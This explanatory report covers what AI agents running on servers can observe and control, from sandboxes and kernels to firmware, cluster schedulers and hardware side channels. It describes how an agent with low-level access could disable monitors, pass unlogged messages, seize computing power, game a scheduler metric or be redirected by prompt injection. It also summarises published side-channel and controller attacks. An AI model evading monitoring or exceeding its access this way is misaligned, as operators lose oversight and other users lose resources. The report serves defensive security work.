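# Risks when AI agents can observe or control the hardware they run on

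## What can a program see and change on the machine it runs on?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by running commands and calling tools over many steps. The commands run on a physical computer, called the host. Operators often run the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. The sandbox sits on top of other layers of software, from the operating system down to small programs inside the chips, and each layer can usually read and alter the layers above it. An agent that reaches a low layer may therefore be able to switch off the software that monitors it, exchange unlogged messages, or use someone else's computing power. Some operators give agents low-level access so they can tune kernels and schedulers, but an agent can also gain it through a security flaw.

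The usual setting is a server with several GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic for AI models). The server is part of a cluster, which can have from a few such machines to tens of thousands.

### The agent's process and its sandbox

A running program, or process, can ordinarily read and change whatever the account that started it can. For a coding assistant on a developer's laptop, that means the developer's files, programs and network connections. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, studied three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. By default, these agents act with the full authority of the host's user, and sub-agents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task) inherit their parent's permissions. The paper also took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart of each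 in agent products. Eleven had a sound equivalent, while 65, most of them protections, had no equivalent. The count covers mechanisms inside the agent, so putting the whole agent in a sandbox does not change these results, though it can still greatly reduce the damage.

A program run from an ordinary account normally cannot alter other users' files or install a driver. Those powers come with root access, which is full administrative control of an operating system. On a shared server, the people who maintain it hold root access.

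A container is a sandbox that shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024), by Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues at the US standards agency NIST, describes how Linux gives a program in a container its own view of files and processes, limits the resources it can use and filters its requests to the kernel. The software that starts the container can also give it direct access to a device such as a GPU, and the program inside then uses the host's own GPU driver.

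A virtual machine is a sandbox with its own kernel, and a microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine. A program called the hypervisor runs the virtual machines on a host and keeps them apart. A tenant who rents a virtual machine normally has root inside it, while the cloud provider controls the hypervisor. An agent with root in a virtual machine can change everything inside it, including the kernel and any monitoring program, without having any control over the host. A monitor outside the virtual machine therefore keeps working even if an agent takes over the virtual machine. The hypervisor can read and change the memory of every virtual machine it runs, unless special processor features prevent it.

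### The kernel and its drivers

The kernel controls memory, devices and running programs. To open a file or send data, a process must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. Hardware keeps ordinary processes out of the kernel's memory, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) cites this separation as the reason a kernel can enforce limits on an untrusted program. Processes have no such protection from the kernel, whose code can read every process's memory and determine what each process sees, including the list of running programs and the contents of logs. Much of the monitoring software on a host gets its information from the kernel, so anyone who controls the kernel can falsify that information. Administrators have this power, and on many systems root can load new code into a running kernel.

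A driver is the software, usually part of the kernel, that lets programs use a device. The GPU driver runs with the kernel's privileges and handles requests from every user's programs, including those in containers, so a flaw in it is more serious than the same flaw in an ordinary application.

The driver also supplies telemetry, the measurements a machine reports about itself. According to NVIDIA's manual for its GPU management tool, these include power draw, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation and the list of programs computing on the GPU. The manual lists most changes as requiring root (administrator) access, including changes to the power limit, clock speeds and error correction in the GPU's memory, as well as resetting the device. Root access is also needed to turn on or off GPU accounting, which records how much each process has used. An operator can deliberately loosen some of these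 restrictions. NVIDIA's *Device Commands*, from older driver documentation, describes a function that lets an administrator open certain restricted controls to ordinary users for as long as the driver stays loaded.

### Performance counters

A performance counter is a register in a chip that counts events such as memory accesses. Developers read the counters to find out why a program is slow. The counters don't store the data a program works on, but their totals depend on the chip's activity, which on a shared chip includes running other users' programs. The counters can therefore serve as a side channel, an unintended physical or timing effect that reveals information about a computation.

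Until November 2018, an ordinary user's program could read the performance counters on NVIDIA GPUs. That month, NVIDIA issued a security notice in response to the paper *Rendered Insecure*, which found that side-channel attacks on GPUs were practical. Later drivers let administrators block other users from reading the counters, a restriction that NVIDIA's support page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* traces to the notice. NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference*, written for Windows, cites "security reasons" for keeping the counters off by default for non-administrators.

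The restriction is a setting that people who develop GPU software have good reasons to relax. With recent Linux drivers, an administrator can give one user or group access to counters, either for activity in the user's own program or for activity across the whole device. The grant cannot be limited to one GPU, but it covers only GPUs that the user can already use. For containers, a cruder option is to start the container with a general administrative privilege. That privilege covers far more than reading counters, so when someone requests "profiling access" for an agent in a container, it is worth checking which privileges the container will receive.

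### Power caps and clock limits

A power cap sets a limit in watts, and the driver slows the GPU down when its power consumption reaches that limit. A clock limit directly restricts the speed of the chip's cores. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU rated at 700 watts, running language models of about 4 billion parameters.

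When a model writes its answer piece by piece, the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory. In most tests of this phase, the H200 GPU drew between 147 and 292 watts, and power caps from 280 to 700 watts changed its speed by less than 3%. Limiting its clock speed saved up to 32% of the energy and slowed it by less than 1%. The power cap restricted the GPU only when it served many requests at once and wrote long answers, and in those tests a 280-watt cap cut output by up to 44%.

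These numbers come from one GPU, small models and a software mode that leaves the chip idle between steps, so the cap will start to have an effect at different points on other installations. But any power cap does nothing while consumption stays below it, so it limits electricity without reliably limiting computation. An operator who sees that a GPU is within its power budget therefore learns little about whether an agent is using it without permission.

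Whoever runs the machine normally chooses its settings. The computing centre where Ma and colleagues worked caps its H200s at 600 watts instead of the standard 700. NERSC, a US supercomputing centre, offers a power cap but no clock control.

### Direct memory access and the IOMMU

Devices such as GPUs read and write the server's main memory themselves, because they would be slow if the main processor had to copy every piece of data to them. This is called direct memory access, and the kernel's checks on processes do not cover it. *VFIO*, the Linux kernel documentation on giving programs direct use of a device, calls direct memory access "by far the most critical aspect" of keeping such an arrangement secure, because a device that can read and write all of memory can undermine the whole system.

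The IOMMU is hardware that protects against this by limiting which parts of main memory a device can reach. The kernel or hypervisor fills in a table of permitted memory for each device, and the IOMMU checks all transfers that pass through it against the table. This lets a cloud provider give a virtual machine a complete GPU. The tenant gets low-level control of the GPU at nearly full speed, and the GPU can reach the tenant's memory but not the provider's.

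The IOMMU can only check data that passes through it, and some devices in the same enclosure, or behind the same connecting chip, can exchange data without it. Linux groups devices that it cannot isolate from one another and requires each group to have a single owner. The Linux kernel documentation also describes a mode without IOMMU protection, which an administrator has to enable explicitly through a setting with "unsafe" in its name. In a cluster, servers may also read one another's memory over a fast network. Guo and colleagues warn that such transfers may bypass the kernel, and therefore the access rules it enforces.

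The fast links between GPUs also have to be divided among tenants. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on NVIDIA's B300 servers, eight GPUs share two switch chips, and a tenant receives a portion of this network. Software on the host, outside the tenant's virtual machine, sets the division before the virtual machine starts, so even a tenant with root access in a confidential virtual machine depends on the host for this boundary.

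### Firmware and the management controller

Firmware is software stored in a device or motherboard that runs before or beneath the operating system. The motherboard's firmware determines what the server loads when it starts, and GPUs, disks and network cards also have firmware. Manufacturers write it and operators install the updates. A change to firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system, which is why some machines can produce a signed statement of what they have loaded (attestation).

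The baseboard management controller (BMC) gives an even lower level of control. It is a small separate computer on the motherboard that can restart and monitor the server remotely and reinstall its operating system. It runs independently of that operating system and keeps working when the server is off. Administrators need it to manage thousands of machines without walking to each one. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) says an intruder could use the same functions to disable security features that protect the start-up process, manipulate data on attached disks, and spread malicious software across the network.

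NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 flaws in controller firmware from American Megatrends, which supplies much of the industry, and nine working attacks. Some attacks needed a login to the controller, but one worked without a login for anyone who could reach the controller over the network. From the controller, NVIDIA's security researchers then opened a command line on the host without any of the host's passwords. The test machine was running without Secure Boot, which checks that only approved software starts, but the researchers confirmed that the controller could disable it. American Megatrends received the details so that it could patch its firmware. A patch fixes the reported flaws, and a separate management network reduces the number of people and programs that can try to exploit others.

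These were human specialists working directly on the firmware, so their success is not evidence of how often an agent would manage the same, but it does show how much security depends on a component that few security tools inspect. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) notes that malware scanners and similar tools run on the host, above the controller. It adds that the controllers in a GPU cluster often share a management network, so one compromised controller could offer a route to others.

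### The scheduler above the machines

A cluster scheduler decides which jobs run on which machines. Slurm and Kubernetes are the common ones. SchedMD, the company behind Slurm, says it allocates machines to users for a period, starts and monitors their jobs, and manages the queue when demand exceeds supply. Users have tools to submit and cancel jobs and view the queue, while administrators have tools to change the configuration, the list of valid users and the accounts charged for computing time. The scheduler's settings limit how large a job can be, how long it can run, and who can use which machines.

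The scheduler lies outside the individual server, but control over it can give an intruder more power than control over a server, because it acts on behalf of all users. It runs in what Guo and colleagues call the management zone, which only authorised administrators may enter, after extra checks. They also note that, depending on the configuration, root on one computing node may amount to root on all of them. An operator should find out whether this is true of the cluster before giving an agent root on a single server. NIST has since published more specific advice, in which Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapt 60 standard security controls to high-performance clusters.

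### Access granted and access gained

A program observes the hardware when it reads a temperature and controls it when it raises a power cap. Observing is the lesser privilege, but it carries enough risk that NVIDIA restricted access to its counters. Anyone who controls the host can usually get the readings too.

It also matters how an agent got its access. An administrator who grants access, for example by opening the counters to the agent's account, can later narrow or withdraw it. If the agent instead gains access through a flaw in a driver, the remedy is a patch or a stronger boundary. Many cases fall in between, because someone granted more access than they intended. Examples include a container with a general administrative privilege and root on a node that counts as root everywhere.

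Agents often have more access than they need. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* notes that an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them. This departs from least privilege, the rule that a program should get only the access its task needs.

### How harm can start

An agent may pursue its task by unauthorised means. If an operator asks it to make a training job finish sooner, it could raise the job's priority above that of other people's jobs, or stop a monitoring program that slows the job down. It could do either without a hostile aim if it has more access than the task justifies. Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to agent products that treat the model as a cooperative component, whereas operating systems treat any running program as possibly hostile. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge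 and colleagues, 2026) adopts the stricter assumption and treats the model as an untrusted user whose actions another component has to check.

An outsider may redirect an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a tool's output, to divert it from its task. The outsider can then use whatever access the agent has. Ordinary operating-system checks are a poor defence because a hidden instruction is well-formed data and, as *AgentKernel* (2026) notes, breaks no rule about system calls. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents of the OpenClaw type, which are general assistants that run on a user's own machine. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the same model input and checked file access with the same privileges they used to process that input. Pirch and colleagues did not study coding agents, but Li and colleagues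 describe the same mixing in them.

The agent may also make a mistake. Guo and colleagues count accidental misconfiguration and faulty user software among the causes of outages that can take down an entire cluster. They are writing about human users, but an agent uses the same commands, and a small error in some of them can have a large effect. For instance, the command that changes error correction on NVIDIA GPUs applies to every GPU in the server unless the user names one.

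The kernel may be unable to distinguish these cases, because in each one an authorised account issues a command that the rules permit. Filtering out hidden instructions helps only against injection, while narrowing the agent's access limits the damage whatever the cause.

In the table, "direct" means the access is enough by itself, and "limited" means the effect stays within the agent's own allotment or depends on a further condition.

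| Kind of access | Who normally holds it | Weakened monitoring | Hidden communication | Taking computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account or container | Any user | Limited: the agent's own files and records | Limited: needs something shared with the other party | Limited: up to the account's quota |
| Root inside a virtual machine | The tenant | Direct for monitors inside it, none for those outside | Limited: needs hardware shared with another tenant | Limited: the processors and GPUs assigned to it |
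| Reading telemetry and performance counters | Users for most telemetry, administrators for counters | Little | Limited: allows receiving, not sending | Little: shows spare capacity without giving access to it |
| Setting power caps and clock limits | Root on the host | Limited: can distort measurements a monitor relies on | Limited: the other party must be able to notice the effect | Limited: changes how fast a GPU works, not who may use it |
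| Device with direct memory access and no IOMMU limits | Nobody, on a well-configured shared host | Direct: reaches the memory of kernel and monitors | Direct: reaches other programs' memory | Direct, by way of the kernel |
| Kernel, driver or root on the host; hypervisor | The machine's administrators or the cloud provider | Direct for the layers above | Direct | Direct: every GPU in the server |
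| Firmware or management controller | Manufacturers and operators | Direct, and out of sight of monitors on the host | Limited: depends on who watches the management network | Direct for the controller, which can restart and reinstall the server |
| Administration of the scheduler | Cluster administrators | Direct for job records | Limited: needs job information that others can see | Direct: sets priorities, limits and allocations |

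## Which AI agents are given access to schedulers, power controls and kernels, and why?

Operators give agents low-level access mainly to save computing power and electricity. In a large fleet of machines, even a tiny improvement saves a lot. Meta (2026) says that a 0.1% slowdown in code that serves more than 3 billion people can use significantly more power. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that Google recovers about 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources with one scheduling rule that an AI system found. Few engineers can do this kind of tuning, and the best settings differ between programs, so most machines run on general-purpose defaults.

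How much access an agent needs depends on who applies its changes. Some systems automatically load code written by an AI model into a running kernel. In others, the agent only proposes changes, which people test and deploy.

### Agents that write schedulers for the kernel

Apart from the cluster scheduler, each Linux machine has a scheduler inside its kernel, which decides which program runs on which processor core. Since version 6.12, a Linux feature called sched_ext has let administrators replace this scheduler while the machine is running. The replacement is an eBPF program, a small program that runs inside the kernel. Before it runs, the kernel's verifier rejects code that could misuse memory or never finish. The kernel can also remove a replacement scheduler that leaves programs stalled.

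In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) first gave Anthropic's Claude Code every permission and asked it to write a simple scheduler. One of three attempts worked. It took 33 minutes and cost $6, while an expert would need about five minutes. For some workloads, the resulting scheduler was slower than the standard one. The agent also needed root access and could crash the machine during testing.

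They then built SchedCP, a software layer that gives an agent tools for working on the scheduler without root access. The agent starts with summaries of processor load and memory use. If it needs more detail, it can use Linux's profiling tools and attach probes to the running kernel. It then adjusts an existing scheduler or writes a new one.

SchedCP checks new code in three stages. First, the kernel's verifier examines it. A second program then looks for scheduler-specific faults, such as starving some programs of processor time. Finally, a trial run in a microVM tests the code's correctness and speed. If the code passes, SchedCP installs it on a trial basis and restores the old scheduler if performance drops. TuxBot, another agent for tuning Linux, also works through an interface that validates its changes.

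Zheng and colleagues tested SchedCP on an 86-core server and an eight-core machine, with Claude Opus 4 as the model. The Linux kernel compiled up to 1.79 times as fast as with the standard scheduler. On a scheduling benchmark, the agent's first choice did worse than the standard scheduler, but after three rounds of feedback it reached 1.6 times the standard throughput. Writing a new scheduler took about 2.5 minutes and cost $0.45. These results are preliminary, based on three runs of each case. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether the checks would stop a scheduler designed to do harm.

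*MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a complete scheduler for each combination of machine, program and competing background work. The system first runs the program under the standard scheduler and records response times, processor use and, where available, hardware counters. The model (GPT-5.5 in the main tests) then writes a plan and the code, which nobody edits by hand. Ordinary scripts compile the code, load it into the running kernel and measure the result. The model receives the errors and measurements, and either repairs the code or tries another strategy.

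The tests covered 120 combinations on one physical computer and four virtual machines. The main measure improved in every combination, by 26.5% on average and 87.3% at most. For the three server programs, that measure was the response time that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed. The programs' average response time got worse in nine of 90 cases, and schedulers written by human experts performed better in some of the comparisons.

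A scheduler can make one program look fast by denying processor time to everything else on the machine. Zhang and colleagues call this a risk of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while defeating its purpose. MorphSched therefore accepts a scheduler only if background work keeps a required share of its normal speed. In one test, the slowest responses of the database Redis became 22.8% faster, while the competing program kept 89.2% of its throughput.

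This rule protects only the programs whose speed MorphSched measures. Monitoring software also needs processor time, so anyone who tries such a system on a monitored machine should measure the monitor's speed too. Zhang and colleagues write that their checks do not formally prove correctness, and that production use would need stronger analysis, longer stress tests and additional safeguards.

In both systems, the model writes code because a language model is far too slow to make each scheduling decision. The code can stay in the kernel after the agent has finished, and withdrawing the agent's access does not remove it. An operator therefore also needs a record of what the agent installed and a way to restore the standard scheduler.

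### An agent that chooses kernel settings

TuneAgent configures the Linux kernel before anyone installs it. Linux has more than 18,000 options that developers can set when they build a kernel, and a bad combination can make the kernel crash or stop it from compiling. In *TuneAgent*, first published in August 2025, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to choose among these options. The agent reads a performance goal, a group of related options, and a knowledge base that includes kernel documentation and past tuning results. It then writes a configuration file, but a person or a script still has to build and install the kernel, so the agent needs no access to a live machine.

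The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and receives a reward for good ones. Because rebuilding and testing a kernel after every attempt would take too long, a second language model estimated each attempt's effect on performance. The final results come from real benchmarks. TuneAgent's best kernel scored 5.6% higher than the default on UnixBench, a general test of system speed. The gains reached 51.8% for the web server Nginx but no more than 3.8% for Redis.

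After training, 93.8% of the model's configurations produced a kernel that compiled and started, up from 58.4% before. About one in sixteen still failed, which is tolerable on a test machine but a good reason not to let the agent install kernels on servers without supervision.

A kernel can start and still lack important protections or monitoring features. Early in training, the model made changes such as turning off file locking, which helps programs avoid overwriting each other's work. After training, it made finer adjustments, including to the kernel's tracing features. Some monitoring tools depend on tracing, so a faster configuration could also record less. Lin and colleagues measured speed and whether the kernel started, so an operator would have to check separately which protections and monitoring features a configuration removes.

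### Code that people review and deploy

AlphaEvolve, which produced Google's scheduling rule, improved the use of Google's data centres without controlling any of their machines. It is a coding agent in which Gemini language models propose programs and automatic tests score them. The best programs become the starting point for the next round.

AlphaEvolve found a short formula for Borg, the cluster scheduler in Google's data centres, that scores how well a waiting job fits each machine. Fit matters because when a machine runs out of memory, no job can use its remaining free processors. Google tested the formula in a simulator built from past workloads, then on recent workloads not used in the search, and then introduced it across the fleet. By May 2025 it had been in production for more than a year.

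The formula can do little damage because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad version could waste capacity but could not send a job to an unsuitable machine. The formula is also only a few lines long, and Google DeepMind counts its readability as a practical advantage. A MorphSched scheduler, by contrast, has hundreds of lines, and each combination of machine and workload gets its own, so reviewing them all carefully would take much of the time that the automation saves.

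Google also added one of AlphaEvolve's circuit changes to an upcoming TPU, the company's own AI chip, on condition that the circuit passed correctness tests. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), by May 2026 the agent was a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing the next TPUs.

Any Google Cloud customer can now run AlphaEvolve on their own code, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026). The customer supplies a starting program and a way to score the results, and decides how carefully to review the code AlphaEvolve produces before using it.

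Meta gives its agents access to more information but also leaves the final decision to engineers. When a service slows down, an agent can look at profiling data, configuration history and source code. It then writes a fix and sends it for review to the engineer whose change caused the problem. Meta says automated diagnosis can shorten an investigation from about ten hours to half an hour. The wider efficiency programme has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power, but Meta does not say how much of that came from the agents.

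In this arrangement, the reviewing engineer is the main safeguard. Meta expects its agents to handle a growing number of improvements that engineers would never get to themselves. If proposals increase faster than the time available to review them, engineers could end up approving changes without properly checking them.

### GPU power and clock speeds

Automation at this level doesn't always need an agent. GreenLLM and a controller from the company Xenoscube are conventional algorithms that adjust GPU power while a language model serves users. They compare measurements with a target and change a setting.

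A GPU running a language model first processes the user's whole prompt, which takes intensive calculation, and then writes the response, during which it mostly waits for memory. *GreenLLM* (Liu, Zapater and colleagues, 2025) controls the GPU's clock speed separately in each phase. During writing, the controller reads the output rate every 20 milliseconds and lowers the clock speed if full speed is unnecessary. In tests that replayed recorded traffic from Alibaba and Microsoft's Azure on a server with eight A100 GPUs, the controller cut energy use by up to 34% compared with NVIDIA's default settings. Throughput did not fall, and missed response-time targets rose by less than 3.5%.

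*Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes Xenoscube's controller for servers that process prompts on one set of GPUs and write answers on another. The controller limits the clock speed of the first set and the power of the second. With a 480-billion-parameter model on eight B200 GPUs, its balanced mode produced 20.4% more text per unit of energy, and requests took 3.5% longer on average. The fixed power-saving profile that NVIDIA ships for the same GPUs produced 8.6% more text per unit of energy, and requests took 5.2% longer.

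Power caps made little difference in the writing tests by Ma and colleagues because most were above the GPU's normal power draw. Xenoscube's controller measures that draw and, in its energy-saving modes, sets the cap below it. The savings also depend on the model. Both main tests used models that activate only part of their network for each piece of text, and the savings were about a fifth as large with a model that activates its whole network. The controller has a safeguard that loosens the limits when responses become too slow, but the tests never triggered it, so its effectiveness is unproven.

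These controllers normally need root on the host, but they use it for one narrow purpose. They read only numbers, so prompt injection cannot redirect them. A language model would be too slow to react every 20 milliseconds, but an agent could still choose the controller's targets, for example by accepting lower speed at night to save energy. The agent would need a way to send the controller targets within fixed limits, but it would not need root.

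### Clusters and firmware

OpenAI used its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to adjust the size of its GPU clusters as traffic changed during the model's launch in February 2026, according to *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). OpenAI's researchers had also used Codex to monitor and debug the model's training run. OpenAI does not describe the agent's permissions or whether a person approved its changes. The agent would have needed some authority over the cluster to add GPUs itself, but only access to traffic figures to recommend adding them.

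Most published work on supercomputers is less specific about agents. *What Artificial Intelligence can do for High-Performance Computing systems?* (Pochelu, Cartiaux and Schleich, 2026) reviews 74 papers on using AI to improve these systems, selected from about 1,800 publications. Scheduling was the most active topic. Some of the schedulers are research systems, while others combine machine learning with fixed rules and are better suited to production. Pochelu and colleagues count conventional optimisation methods as AI, so we can't tell from the 74 papers how many agents are in use. They also observe that rule-based methods are often still easier to deploy and maintain. Researchers have nevertheless built a security benchmark for agents on supercomputers.

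In *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching*, Abtahi and Azim (2025) had GPT-4 write firmware for small devices such as sensors and industrial controllers. The code ran in an emulator, a program that imitates a device, rather than on real hardware. Automated tools fed the code malformed data and searched it for flaws. Specialised agents helped analyse the results, and the language model wrote patches.

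This process fixed 92.4% of the flaws that the tools identified. The figure doesn't include flaws the tools missed. Abtahi and Azim did not test server firmware or management controllers.

### Access and stage of deployment

All the systems here that load new code into a running kernel are research prototypes. In production, people at Google and Meta decide what to deploy. OpenAI has not published enough to show whether its agent works the same way. In the table, "bounded changes" means that a system can alter only certain settings, and "checked code" means code that has passed the kernel's verifier.

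| System | Access | What limits it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, for Borg | None to live machines | People test and deploy its code | Production |
| Meta's efficiency agents | Read only | Engineers review each fix | Production |
| GPT-5.3-Codex at OpenAI | Changes to cluster size | Not published | Production |
| TuneAgent | Bounded changes, in a file | Someone must build and install the kernel | Research prototype |
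| GreenLLM (conventional algorithm) | Bounded changes to clock speeds | Response-time targets | Research prototype |
| Xenoscube's controller (conventional algorithm) | Bounded changes to clock speeds and power caps | Limits measured in advance | Commercial system, tested by its maker |
| SchedCP | Checked code in the kernel | Three stages of checks, then a trial installation | Research prototype |
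| MorphSched | Checked code in the kernel | Verifier and test runs | Research prototype |
| Claude Code with root, as tested by Zheng and colleagues | Arbitrary code in the kernel | Almost nothing | Single experiment |
| GPT-4 writing device firmware | None to real hardware | Emulator and automated tests | Research prototype |

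## What can an agent learn by measuring the hardware?

The processor measurements that help an agent tune a scheduler can also reveal what someone else's program is doing on a shared machine. Researchers have used them to identify the websites a person visits, time their typing and recover encryption keys. Some of these attacks needed only an ordinary user account, and manufacturers have since restricted access to several of the measurements.

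### Why measurements reveal data

Each time a transistor in a processor switches on or off, it uses a tiny amount of energy. Which transistors switch depends on the data, so the same program can use slightly different amounts of energy when it runs on different data. Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting* gives a simple example, in which a program uses 169 joules with one set of data and 171 joules with another. Someone who knows both figures and sees a reading of 171 can tell which data the program used.

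Time and event counts can also reveal what other programs are doing, often because programs share parts of a chip. One shared part is the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. When one program fills the cache, it pushes out another program's data. The second program has to fetch that data again, so it runs a little slower and its count of failed cache look-ups rises. Anyone watching that count learns something about the first program without reading its memory, so the kernel's memory protection does not prevent it.

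A single reading rarely reveals much, so attackers usually first record readings during known activities, such as opening each of 100 websites, and train a program to recognise the patterns. To recover an encryption key, they need many measurements and statistical analysis.

### Performance counters on GPUs

In *Rendered Insecure* (2018), Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues used one program to spy on another that shared its GPU. The spying program ran from an ordinary user account. The driver let it read only its own performance counters, but the other program's activity changed those counts. The researchers found the weaknesses on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, but their detailed results come from one desktop card.

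The researchers used the counters to identify which of 200 popular websites a person had opened, with about 93% accuracy. Readings of free GPU memory gave about 90% accuracy, or 59% with the browser's default settings. The memory readings also revealed when a person pressed each key in a password box, which can help an attacker guess the password.

Another attack used the counters to estimate the number of inputs to a simple benchmark neural network, and 88.6% of its estimates were correct. The experiment recovered only this number, although the paper describes the result as recovering the network's internal structure. It did not recover the trained values that make a model worth stealing.

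NVIDIA gave the counter leak a severity score of 2.2 out of 10. Since early 2019, a driver setting has been able to block ordinary users from reading the counters, but it does not cover the free-memory readings used in the keystroke attack. Newer Linux drivers also have permissions for individual users. If the older setting leaves the counters open, every user has full access regardless of those permissions, so operators need to check both. NVIDIA plans to remove the older setting in a future release.

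Counters on the links between GPUs can also reveal other users' activity, even from another virtual machine.

### Energy readings on processors

Attacks based on power consumption used to require physical access and equipment such as an oscilloscope. *PLATYPUS* (Lipp, Kogler et al., 2020) showed that software could carry them out on Intel's server, desktop and laptop processors. These processors report their own energy use, and on Linux any logged-in user could read the figures by default. Intel warned that an attacker could use them to infer secrets, including encryption keys, from other users' programs or from the kernel.

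The readings also exposed data inside SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of the processor that the rest of the machine should be unable to read or alter. Intel considers most attacks of this kind difficult and slow, because the readings are coarse and change only about once a millisecond.

Linux now lets only root read the energy readings by default. AMD processors had the same problem and received a similar Linux fix, according to Oberhuber (2025). Restricting access to root does not protect SGX, which is supposed to keep its secrets even from an attacker who controls the operating system. Intel therefore changed its microcode, the low-level software inside the processor. In 2020 it replaced the measured energy with an estimate based on the processor's activity whenever SGX was on. In 2021 it switched to adding random noise to the readings, and in 2024 it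 revised the noise for server processors. In Intel's example, the program that used 169 joules with one set of data and 171 with the other might now show anything from 165 to 185 joules with either. Administrators can also turn the noise on without SGX, and nobody can then turn it off until the machine restarts.

Someone who controls the host may still find other readings. In *OOPS!*, Mishra, Arya and colleagues found that the management controller on an Intel server with a fourth-generation Xeon processor could obtain energy figures without the added noise. By combining those figures with software on the host, they recovered encryption keys from SGX and from TDX, Intel's protection for whole virtual machines. Intel responded that attacks through the controller's power readings were out of scope for SGX and TDX in that generation of products.

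AMD (2026) described a related attack on its EPYC server processors, in which a malicious hypervisor uses energy readings to extract secrets from confidential virtual machines, whose memory it should be unable to read. AMD regards the attack as a new way to exploit known weaknesses. AMD's newer protection for these machines, SEV-SNP, has an option that denies the hypervisor these readings. AMD did not design the older SEV-ES to withstand a fully malicious hypervisor.

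Performance counters can also leak data from confidential virtual machines. Intel turns the counters off when a TDX virtual machine runs, but *TELESCOPE* (Rauscher, Weissteiner and Gruss, 2026) found eight that recorded activity across the whole processor core. From the host, the researchers recovered a private encryption key and read the virtual machine's memory at 52.6 bits per second. AMD has said its protections do not cover performance counters, according to SecurityWeek. AMD advises developers to write programs whose memory accesses and sequence of steps do not depend on secret data.

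All three attacks on protected virtual machines require control of the host, its hypervisor or its management controller. An agent confined to an ordinary virtual machine controls none of these, and the hypervisor can withhold energy readings from it. The attacks matter more when an agent administers a host that runs other people's confidential virtual machines.

### Changes in clock speed

Even if the energy readings are hidden, timing can reveal information, because processors adjust their clock speed to stay within power and temperature limits. *Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) showed that these adjustments can depend on the data being processed, so a program may take slightly longer with some data. An attacker can exploit this by sending the machine requests and timing the replies, without power readings or an account on the machine.

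The researchers recovered a complete secret key from software for SIKE, an encryption scheme then under consideration as a US standard. The software took the same number of steps for every key, which was the accepted defence against timing attacks. Cryptographers have since broken SIKE by other means, but follow-up work in 2023 found that the same effect threatens other encryption software and can leak parts of web pages in the Chrome browser.

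Intel says the effect occurs on all its processors, and AMD lists several of its desktop, mobile and server models as affected. The researchers' website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, last updated in May 2023, says that neither company planned a microcode fix, so developers of encryption software have to protect their own programs. Cloudflare and Microsoft did so for SIKE, and their changes made the step that recovers the shared key 5% and 11% slower, respectively.

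Administrators can turn off the feature that temporarily raises the clock speed. This prevented the leak in the researchers' tests, but it makes the processor significantly slower. It also may not be enough. HKCERT's *New Hertzbleed side channel attack affects Intel AMD CPUs* reproduces a statement from Intel that the leak can occur with or without the feature.

### Agents that search for side channels

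Human specialists found all the leaks described so far. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SCAgent, a system that uses language models to automate much of this search. SCAgent looks for measurements that let one iPhone app work out what a person is doing in another. The spying app runs in the background and doesn't need the user to approve any permissions.

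SCAgent first uses an agent to explore apps as a person would, while a language model identifies actions that could reveal something private, such as recording a pregnancy. A model then reads system documentation and proposes measurements that might reveal when those actions occur. A model in a separate role checks each proposal and sends back the reasons for any rejection. Finally, a classifier tries to recognise the actions from a selection of the accepted measurements.

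A proposal passes only if it agrees with the documentation, an ordinary app can take the measurement, and a small test distinguishes the activities at least twice as well as guessing. With Gemini 3 Pro in both roles, 39 of 80 proposals passed. Of the 41 rejected, 30 revealed too little, 10 relied on access that a background app does not have, and 1 was a duplicate.

The 39 channels span 24 system interfaces, and earlier studies of iPhones had not reported them. The last check is lenient, so some of the channels are not serious leaks on their own. With 100 possible answers, an accuracy of 2% is enough to pass.

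Combinations of channels were much more revealing. SCAgent identified which of 100 apps a person had opened with 98.1% accuracy, and which of 100 websites with 96.7%. Without any previously known channels, it still reached 95.0% for apps and 90.1% for websites. Even free disk space identified the app 93.1% of the time. Most tests used older versions of Apple's iOS, but a smaller trial on iOS 26.4.2 reached 82.0% for apps and 96.5% for websites.

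Generating and checking ten proposals cost about $0.22 in model fees. Xu and colleagues told Apple about the channels in January 2026, and Apple was still examining them when the researchers wrote the paper. A test app that could take the measurements passed Apple's App Store review, but the researchers never released it.

These results are for phones, and SCAgent did not search for attacks that use power consumption or direct access to a processor's internal state. Other agents work closer to the chip, including *ProcReverser* (2026), which analyses undocumented processor behaviour, and *uGen* (2026), which writes demonstrations of processor attacks.

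### Physical effects that nobody asked for

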